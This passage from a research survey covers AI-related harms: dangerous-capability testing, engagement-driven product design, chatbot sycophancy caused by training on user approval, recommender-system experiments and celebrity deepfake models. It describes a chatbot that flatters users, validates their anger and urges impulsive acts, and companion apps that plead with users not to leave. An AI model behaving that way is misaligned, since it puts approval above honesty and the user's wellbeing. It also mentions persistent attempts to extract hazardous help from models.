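### What a capability score leaves out

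High scores on tests of dangerous capability do not show that anyone has suffered harm or will. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who designed one such test, say in *FUSE* that realized harm also depends on the user's intent and on how a company deploys the model. They assume an attacker who understands science in general but has no specialist knowledge or laboratory. Their test does not cover the physical work of making a weapon.

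Jin and colleagues measured how much twelve commercial models knew about chemical and biological hazards, how well they resisted persistent attempts to get their help, and how usable their answers were when they gave in. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the more resistant ones gave no less usable answers when they gave in. Ranking the models by knowledge alone could therefore misjudge which are more dangerous. Another AI model did the scoring, and its scores were about 18 to 24 points out of 100 higher than those of human experts, so Jin and colleagues use them only to rank models.

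People who favour capability testing can reply that it is most informative when a model fails. If a model cannot help with a necessary step, nobody will get that help from it, however many people want it. A finding that the model can help is much less informative, because the amount of harm then depends on demand, access and whatever else an attacker needs. Even Dario Amodei, who heads a company that uses capability thresholds, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

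### Common harms that need little capability

Another objection is that thresholds for catastrophe overlook the harms that fill the incident databases. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm on the same scale or at the same cost without advanced AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. A sexual deepfake can devastate its victim, but it does not kill thousands of people. Dependence on a companion chatbot develops too slowly to count as immediate.

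OpenAI used to track persuasion as well. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that it had stopped. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

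The companies reply that the frameworks are only part of their safety work. OpenAI says it deals with many less severe harms in other ways, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This is a fair answer to the charge of neglect. But because the companies chose the thresholds for a different purpose, the thresholds don't show which harms are common.

The line between severe and ordinary harm is less clear than the reply suggests. If AI-assisted fraud cost ten million people $20,000 each, the total would be $200 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe economic damage, though no single theft would come close. OpenAI does consider volume in cybersecurity, where its High threshold covers models that could greatly increase the number of attacks of existing kinds. Similar reasoning could apply to fraud, but estimating the total would require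 knowing how many people want to commit it.

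## The view that product design creates the demand

The demand and capability views mostly take people's wants as given. Supporters of the design view argue that products built to hold attention or win approval partly create the wants they serve, so how people use a product is a poor guide to what they wanted before using it. They apply this view mainly to social media and chatbots, where the person harmed is often the user.

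Companies refine such products with A/B tests, showing different versions to different users and keeping the one that does better. They usually judge this by clicks, viewing time or ratings, because those are easy to measure. This process can make a product hard to stop using even if nobody at the company decided that it should be.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how a platform can misjudge what its users want even if it only wants to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

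The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks through a stream of items such as videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise be doing.
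- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net benefit of *v* − *W*. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W* in lost time. Adding the phases gives:

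expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The platform can observe how many items a user views but not how much the user benefits. The user's reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose that *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, and that the platform can change only *p*.

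| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, viewing triples and the user's benefit disappears. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no net benefit, whatever numbers are chosen. As long as the user still gains something from visiting, the platform can make its content a little more moreish without driving them away. The user quits abruptly once visiting would leave them worse off, which may be why some people delete accounts they use heavily.

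Content that is more moreish can also be better. If *v* in the example rose with *p*, from 3 towards 5, the user's benefit would climb from 4 to 5 as *p* went from 0 to 0.5, and then fall. Up to that point, a platform that pursued viewing time would also be helping its users, but it could not tell from the length of their visits when to stop. Viewing time can even rise because content has become less useful, for example when a series of long tutorials replaces a short one that would have answered the question.

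Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users know what they will get from an average visit. A user who underestimated *p* might keep visiting at a loss. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Anyone who thinks idle pleasures count as much as plans would consider the user's losses smaller.

In the model, a platform can exploit an impulse, but neither self's tastes change. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes what a person wants later. Showing that products create demand in this stronger sense requires evidence about habits.

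### Evidence that people use more than they want

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for both habits and self-control problems in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and the group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the first three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the next three. About a fifth of the reduction therefore outlasted the payments by several weeks, which suggests that past use had been producing some of the demand.

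Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, and most participants in it could not immediately override them. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to have the limits for three weeks, which someone content with the time they spent on Instagram would have no reason to do.

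From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes because using an app too much today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade. The participants were volunteers at the start of a pandemic, and surveys guided them through setting limits. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population increased the estimate. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

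People would presumably have chosen the other 69% of their use in advance. The 31% is not the share of use that design creates, because the experiment varied payments and limits but left the apps unchanged. Many participants also said they ate too much unhealthy food and exercised too little, so app design may not explain all of their overuse. Experiments that change the feed test the effect of design more directly.

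People who overuse a product may still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, and they cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Researchers typically estimate such benefits by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it.

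Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this is the wrong comparison. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, with some chance that the researchers would act on the answers. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something.

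These answers are consistent if being left out is worse than taking part. Suppose a student's wellbeing is $0 in a world without TikTok and −$24 if everyone, including the student, uses it. If the student would demand $55 to quit while everyone else stays, their wellbeing as the only one without it must be −$79. The student is then better off using TikTok, even though they would prefer that it did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it can affect even people with perfect self-control.

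The experiment probably gives a better idea of the direction of the effect than of its size, because only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The TikTok figure was far lower than the 60% who would pay for such a world. Navigation apps, used as a comparison, showed no such trap.

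The pressure in this experiment comes from other students, so any popular network might produce it. But Bursztyn and colleagues point out that sellers can profit from making non-users feel worse. For example, iPhones show messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and messages from Android phones in green, so a teenager without an iPhone stands out.

### Training a chatbot on approval

For chatbots, the design view concerns training as well as the interface. Developers collect ratings of a model's answers, for example through ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They turn these ratings into a score, called a reward, and train the model to give high-scoring answers more often. If people rate agreement a little more highly than criticism, the model learns to agree with them, a tendency known as sycophancy.

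Training can turn a mild preference among users into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 55% of flattering answers and 50% of candid ones. A model trained hard enough on that signal alone would flatter nearly everyone, because flattery would be more likely to get a thumbs-up in every conversation.

Something like this happened at OpenAI after it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of other rewards.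 Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in A/B tests rated it well, and OpenAI released it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update did well in tests but drew complaints from users within days. People may enjoy a flattering answer in the moment but dislike being flattered once they reflect on it, which would explain both results, although the people who complained may not have been the ones who gave good ratings.

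Experiments confirm that many people like flattery, up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The flattering system was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

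Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same model. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, while the default version had no such instructions. Half the participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week, and the rest got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly agreeable version 9%.

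Participants did not rate either agreeable version above the default. One possible reason is that the default was already sycophantic. It sided with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, so ordinary training may already produce about as much flattery as most people want.

The evidence on harm is mixed. Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or how well they wrote, but they had about 50 people per version in each task, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The study in which people chose among three systems also found that flattering AI made contact with other people feel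 more effortful and less satisfying over time. If that result holds up, a flattering chatbot can increase demand for itself by making human contact less appealing. Some companion apps try to keep users more directly, by answering a goodbye with a plea to stay.

### The verdicts on addictive design

US courts have begun to consider whether companies are liable for designs that keep people using their products. A young woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube. She said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child and that the addiction had harmed her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues note that hers was the first of thousands of similar cases to reach trial.

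In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Meta is challenging the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

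Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, reported that a Florida teenager settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped the claim against Meta days before the second trial was due to begin. Another case against Meta began in August. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, put the possible damages at up to $1 trillion.

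The K.G.M. jury decided what happened to one person, so its verdict is weak evidence about how much design affects other people. The technology site Techdirt, in *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), goes further, arguing that experts reject the science behind such verdicts. It also objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects. That would get around Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users publish.

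Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the standard American manual of mental disorders does not list social media addiction. They suggest judging a feature by whether users would choose in advance to have it. By this test, a feature is addictive if users would rather do without it but use it anyway, and merely engaging if they would welcome it. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a court can't use records of use to distinguish them. Allcott and colleagues say the distinction needs more research.

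### "Users wanted it"

One objection to explaining harm by demand is that it gives sellers an excuse. A company that says its users wanted a product may mean that their wants caused the harm, or that the company is not to blame for it. The causal claim depends on what would have happened if the same people had used a different design. The moral claim depends on factors such as what the company knew, what it could have done instead, and whether the people harmed had agreed to the risk.

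Whether a product's design causes a harm and whether the company is to blame are separate questions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform's choices cause the harm, but the platform means well and can't see this. It is harder to excuse once surveys show that users regret their visits. The seller of an app that undresses people in photographs may be meeting a demand that existed long before the app, but is still to blame because the people in the photographs didn't consent.

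Consent matters more when the harm falls on the user. About 42% of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and they would lose something from a ban on features they enjoy. But use is weak evidence of consent from someone who would pay to limit their own use. Many of the students who used TikTok would have paid to remove it from their whole campus, so choosing to use it did not mean they were glad it existed.

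### Wants that came first

Defenders of the demand view can reply that people liked praise and feared being left out long before anyone built a feed or a chatbot. A/B tests can only select from things people already respond to, and an endless feed would hold very few people if its content didn't interest them. OpenAI's users also complained when the flattery went too far, so designers can't make people want just anything.

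This reply is strongest for harms that users do to others. Fraudsters already wanted money before they used chatbots, and a product's design mostly affects how easily they get it. The reply is weaker for harms to users themselves, because a general want can become a more specific one. People have always sought advice, for example, but Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" even a year earlier. Some of these users may have had no one else to ask, which would be latent demand, while others may have got used to asking a chatbot instead of a friend, which would be induced demand. Usage figures alone can't separate the two groups.

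Design can also change how much harm an existing desire does. Users' desires can hardly have changed in the three days before OpenAI began to withdraw its ChatGPT update, yet people who brought the chatbot their doubts and anger got a noticeably different response. The update could make it more dangerous to seek reassurance from ChatGPT without creating the desire for reassurance.

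## Do recommender systems lead users to harmful content or follow them?

Recommender systems respond to what users do and influence what users do next, so they could lead users to harmful content or follow them there. Most studies of YouTube suggest that extreme videos mainly reach people who already want them. Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, show that ranking can also change some of people's opinions and which accounts they follow. The evidence on teenagers and self-harm is more limited, but teenagers' existing interest and the ranking probably strengthen each other.

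### How platforms rank a feed

A platform gathers posts that a user might see, gives each one a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), most platforms base the score mainly on the chances that the user will click, reply, share or interact in some other way:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted chance of the action)

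A machine-learning model uses what users did with earlier posts to predict the chances of actions such as a like or a reply, and the company chooses how much weight each action gets. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A like then had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. By September 2026 the weight of a reply had fallen to about 5, while a like's was still 0.5, Social Media Today reported.

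That change alone could reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a user will probably like a landscape photograph and is more likely than usual to reply to an angry political post. The chances below are invented, and the scores count only likes and replies.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with replies at 13.5 | Score with replies at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 30% | 1% | 0.285 | 0.200 |
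| Political post | 5% | 3% | 0.430 | 0.175 |

For the same user, the old weights rank the political post first and the new ones rank the photograph first. X also subtracts points for actions that suggest annoyance. A report has a weight of −234, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would report the political post would lower its score by 0.234 points, to below zero. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights apply to predictions about a particular viewer, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports need a large weight because they are so rare.

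Even a company that only wants to follow what its users want has to decide which of their actions to count. A user may reply to a post out of interest or anger, and the ranking formula promotes similar posts in either case.

### Who watches extreme videos

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 to see what they watched and how they got there. They used earlier researchers' labels to sort 974 political channels from far left to far right. In a typical month, about one YouTube user in 2,000 watched mainly far-right channels when watching politics, but about 335,000 Americans watched at least some far-right content.

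The far-right group shrank slightly after 2016, while far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. Munger and Phillips found that views of extreme channels fell from 2017 onward. Both findings could be right if fewer people each watched for longer, though the two studies also covered different channels.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that about 36% of views of far-right videos came straight after another YouTube video, when a recommendation might have prompted them. Another 8% came from YouTube's home page, which also shows recommendations. Recommendations could therefore have directly prompted at most about 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% for mainstream left-leaning channels. Links from other websites led to 41% of far-right views. Far-right videos were also no more common late in a viewing session, or in longer sessions, as would be expected if recommendations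 were gradually pulling people to the right. People in the far-right group were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites.

These records show what people clicked, but not what YouTube offered them or how they first discovered a channel. Someone who reaches a channel through a link on a far-right website may have found that website because of a video YouTube recommended years earlier.

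For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) also recorded the recommendations. Their 1,181 American participants installed a browser extension in the second half of 2020 and kept it for a median of 133 days. The researchers distinguished extremist channels from "alternative" ones, which mostly oppose progressive movements on race and gender without openly endorsing the far right.

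Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. That 0.6% is only about seven people, so the exact figure is uncertain. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of extremist views. Many participants had answered questions about women and race in 2018. The researchers' model predicted that people with the least hostile views of women would watch alternative channels for less than a minute a week, and those with the most hostile views for more than six hours.

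Chen and colleagues also defined going down a YouTube "rabbit hole" as following a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to any channel of that kind. This happened in only 0.01% of video visits, but 3% of participants did it at least once. The same share of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be about 7.5 million people in five months, though most of them presumably watched one video and moved on.

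When someone was watching a video from an alternative channel, 48% of the recommendations beside it were for other videos from such channels. Some subscribers may also have discovered these channels through recommendations before the study began. Even the 2018 survey may have been too late to measure their views before YouTube could influence them.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), a review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, agrees with Simon, Altay and Mercier that exposure to false content is also concentrated in a narrow, motivated fringe. It argues that platforms should be held accountable for what happens in that fringe, where the risk of real harm is greatest. The review is not a wholly independent check, because its team includes researchers from both of the YouTube studies above. It also acknowledges that evidence from outside the United States and Western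 Europe is scarce.

The concentration of harmful viewing among a few users is consistent with the view that user demand decides which harms occur, but does not prove it. Viewing would be just as concentrated if a recommender system had no effect on most people and a strong effect on a few susceptible ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know what the heavy viewers would have watched under a different system.

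### Bots that copy real people

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested this with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. In each test, four bots watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed only recommendations. One of these took the top suggestion beside the video, another took a random suggestion from the same list, and the third took a random suggestion from the home page.

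The researchers used 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched mainly far-right news. On average, all three bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. For the bot that took the top suggestion, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003 points on the researchers' partisanship scale. Thirty such videos would widen it by about 0.09 points, slightly more than the scale's standard deviation of 0.08.

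In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching a centrist person's videos. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the list beside the video after about 30 centrist videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

These results are good evidence that blindly accepting YouTube's suggestions in early 2023 did not usually take people further right. They are weaker evidence about what people would watch without recommendations, because the real users had also seen recommendations and chosen some of them. Someone who always picked the most partisan of 20 suggestions would appear in this experiment to have a strong preference for partisan videos, even if they would never have searched for them. The experiment also can't use bots to test whether watching a video changes someone's opinions, because bots have no opinions.

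Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that their experiment applies only to the period after YouTube changed its recommender system in 2019, because nobody outside YouTube can recreate the earlier system. YouTube later said that the changes had halved the time people spent watching recommended videos that came close to breaking its rules. If that figure is right, recommendations had been responsible for a good deal of the time spent on such videos, although some viewers may have found the same material elsewhere.

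### Changing people's feeds at random

Experiments on real users can measure changes in opinion as well as in viewing. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The study covered more than 20,000 people on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. Compared with that feed, the usual ranking showed people fewer political posts and fewer posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it showed them more uncivil posts. The switch had no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

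Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that turning an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so some users of each feed switched and others stayed. This let them separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

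Turning the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

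The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news outlets. About 12% of people who switched to it ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8% of those who did not. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, so they would keep seeing such posts even with the algorithm off.

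The new follows could be a case of induced demand. But the changes in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, so the algorithm may partly have introduced people to accounts they would always have liked. Only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and because they had chosen it, they may have reacted differently from other users. A move towards conservative opinions is also not a harm in itself. The experiment is still evidence that ranking can influence people, and the same mechanism could work for harmful content.

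Other research on X suggests that ranking by engagement reflects what people react to more than what they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users to rate posts from their own algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm showed them more posts that were emotional and hostile to their political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility but may also have contained more posts that confirmed users' existing views.

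*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a questionnaire about their values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) explains that people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), users who could set the importance of different values produced feeds very different from the ones X gave them.

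Some caution is needed because people may describe themselves as more high-minded than they are, and may find an argument worthwhile even though it makes them angry. Still, these studies weaken the defence that an engagement-ranked feed simply gives people what they want, because it gives them more of what they react to, which is only partly what they want.

### Why the results differ

The YouTube studies mostly measured whether people watched extreme videos, while the experiments on X measured opinions on current events. Both findings can be true, because an algorithm could shift opinions without sending anyone to an extremist channel. The platforms also differed, in that YouTube had reduced recommendations of borderline videos while X's algorithm was promoting political activists.

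Studies done at different times are even harder to compare. Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, found that views of posts by X's owner, Elon Musk, rose by 138% after 13 July 2024, and that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than progressive ones. An experiment on X in 2025 might therefore have produced different results from one in 2023. A company can also change how it ranks posts during an experiment without telling the researchers.

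The Meta and X experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of turning Meta's algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on political attitudes when they turned X's algorithm off. It is still unknown whether turning on Meta's algorithm for new users would have changed their opinions.

Results also differ within X. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had no effect on how people felt about the opposing party, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found an effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They used a browser extension to move posts hostile to political opponents or to democracy up or down the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on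 a 100-point scale. The extension moved only one kind of post, while switching the whole algorithm on or off changes many kinds at once, and their effects may cancel out.

### Self-harm and eating disorders

People who seek out extreme political videos often endorse what they see, but a teenager with an eating disorder may be drawn to extreme dieting videos while wishing they would stop appearing. The teenager's interest is real but may be part of the illness.

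Audits show that TikTok can respond to such an interest within minutes. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened accounts posing as 13-year-olds in four countries. Its researchers paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them. TikTok recommended content about suicide within 2.6 minutes in the fastest case, and content about eating disorders within eight. It recommended about 12 times as many suicide and self-harm videos to accounts with "loseweight" in their usernames as to the other accounts. TikTok replied that the test did not reflect how real people use the app. The group also counted recovery videos together with harmful ones, so its figures probably overstate the danger.

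Studies of actual users avoid the first problem. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) examined about a million videos that TikTok had shown to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The people with eating disorders received over four times as many dieting videos and more than 40 times as many videos that promoted eating disorders. Reuters reported in October 2025 on an internal Meta study with a similar pattern. Of the posts seen by teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% focused on bodies, judged them or concerned disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

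Neither comparison shows whether the posts make teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers look for the posts, and Meta's researchers said that they could not tell. Both could be true, because a ranking based on past behaviour can enlarge a small initial interest. In an invented example, dieting videos make up 5% of a teenager's feed. The teenager watches them longer than other videos, so the system increases their share by half each week, and after four weeks they make up about 25%. This growth requires both the teenager's initial interest and a ranking that responds to it.

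Ranking by viewing time makes such a loop more likely, because people can linger over something without wanting more of it. Narayanan praised Twitter's 2023 formula for apparently ignoring how long people paused on a post. By 2026, according to JOPR, X's formula gave a small weight to each predicted second of viewing.

A platform can weaken the loop without knowing whether the interest or the videos came first. It could stop treating the time people spend on dieting and self-harm videos as a reason to recommend more of them. Anyone who wanted the videos could still search for them, and how much people then watched would measure demand better than their viewing does now.

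## Sexual and political deepfakes compared

A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image, video or audio recording of something that never happened. Similar software can put an actress into a pornographic scene or words into a politician's mouth, so comparing the two uses shows how much demand matters when the technology is roughly the same. Members of the public have made far more sexual deepfakes than political ones. Demand explains much of that difference but not all of it, because a political hoax, unlike a sexual deepfake, has to fool people to work.

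The imbalance dates back to at least 2019, when Deeptrace, a company that made detection software, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Public warnings at the time were largely about elections. The count probably overstated pornography's share, since pornographic sites advertise their deepfakes while hoaxers conceal that theirs are fake. But demand for sexual fakes predates deepfake technology. As *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out, people were already making them with Photoshop.

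### Building the missing capability

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can filter what users request and receive. Other companies publish models that anyone can download, and users can then train these further to do things the original did poorly or not at all. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's behaviour depends on large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table alone and learns a small correction to it:

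new table = original table + *B* × *A*

People can adapt an image model by training two small tables of numbers, whose product is added to a large table in the original model. A large table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. Two small tables, one with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and the other with 8 rows and 1,000 columns, hold only 16,000 in total. They form a small add-on model that other people can use with the same original. Many add-ons supply a drawing style or a fictional character, and others supply the likeness of a real person.

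Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 such models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where users share them. Users had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers also labelled a separate set of 2,083 models of real people by hand, and 96% depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures don't measure how many sexual deepfakes were made. About 15% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. Still, some users presumably wanted ordinary pictures of a favourite singer, but someone who downloads a model once can make any number of images with it.

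The hundred most popular celebrity models are better evidence about what users wanted. Two depicted groups. Of the other 98, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult entertainment and 13 internet personalities. None depicted someone known mainly as a politician, although the same technique would work for politicians. Low demand may not fully explain their absence. The original models may already produce passable likenesses of famous politicians, and a hoaxer might need only one picture.

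Users can therefore build and share a capability that a model's developer left out, and testing the original model would not reveal it. In such cases demand leads to the capability, but what developers release also matters. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better model that users could cheaply adapt. In December, 44% of the Flux add-ons uploaded to Civitai were for making images of real people. Demand for such images is unlikely to have grown much that August, so the better model probably caused most of the jump.

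### Requests with money attached

Civitai also let users offer payment for things they could not make or find. These offers measure demand more directly than downloads do, because they were for things that did not yet exist. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected all 4,847 requests that were public at the time, covering October 2023 to January 2025.

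About 62% of the requests were for add-on models, which can be used repeatedly, and 30% were for images. Sexual or otherwise adult material accounted for 48% of requests overall. Its share rose steadily, and from September 2024 it made up more than half of each week's requests. The category is broad, since Civitai's adult ratings also cover graphic violence and partial nudity.

Only 323 requests, about 7%, were for images of real people, and just 24 of those were openly explicit. The targets were women in 289 requests and men in 31. Actors were the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models.

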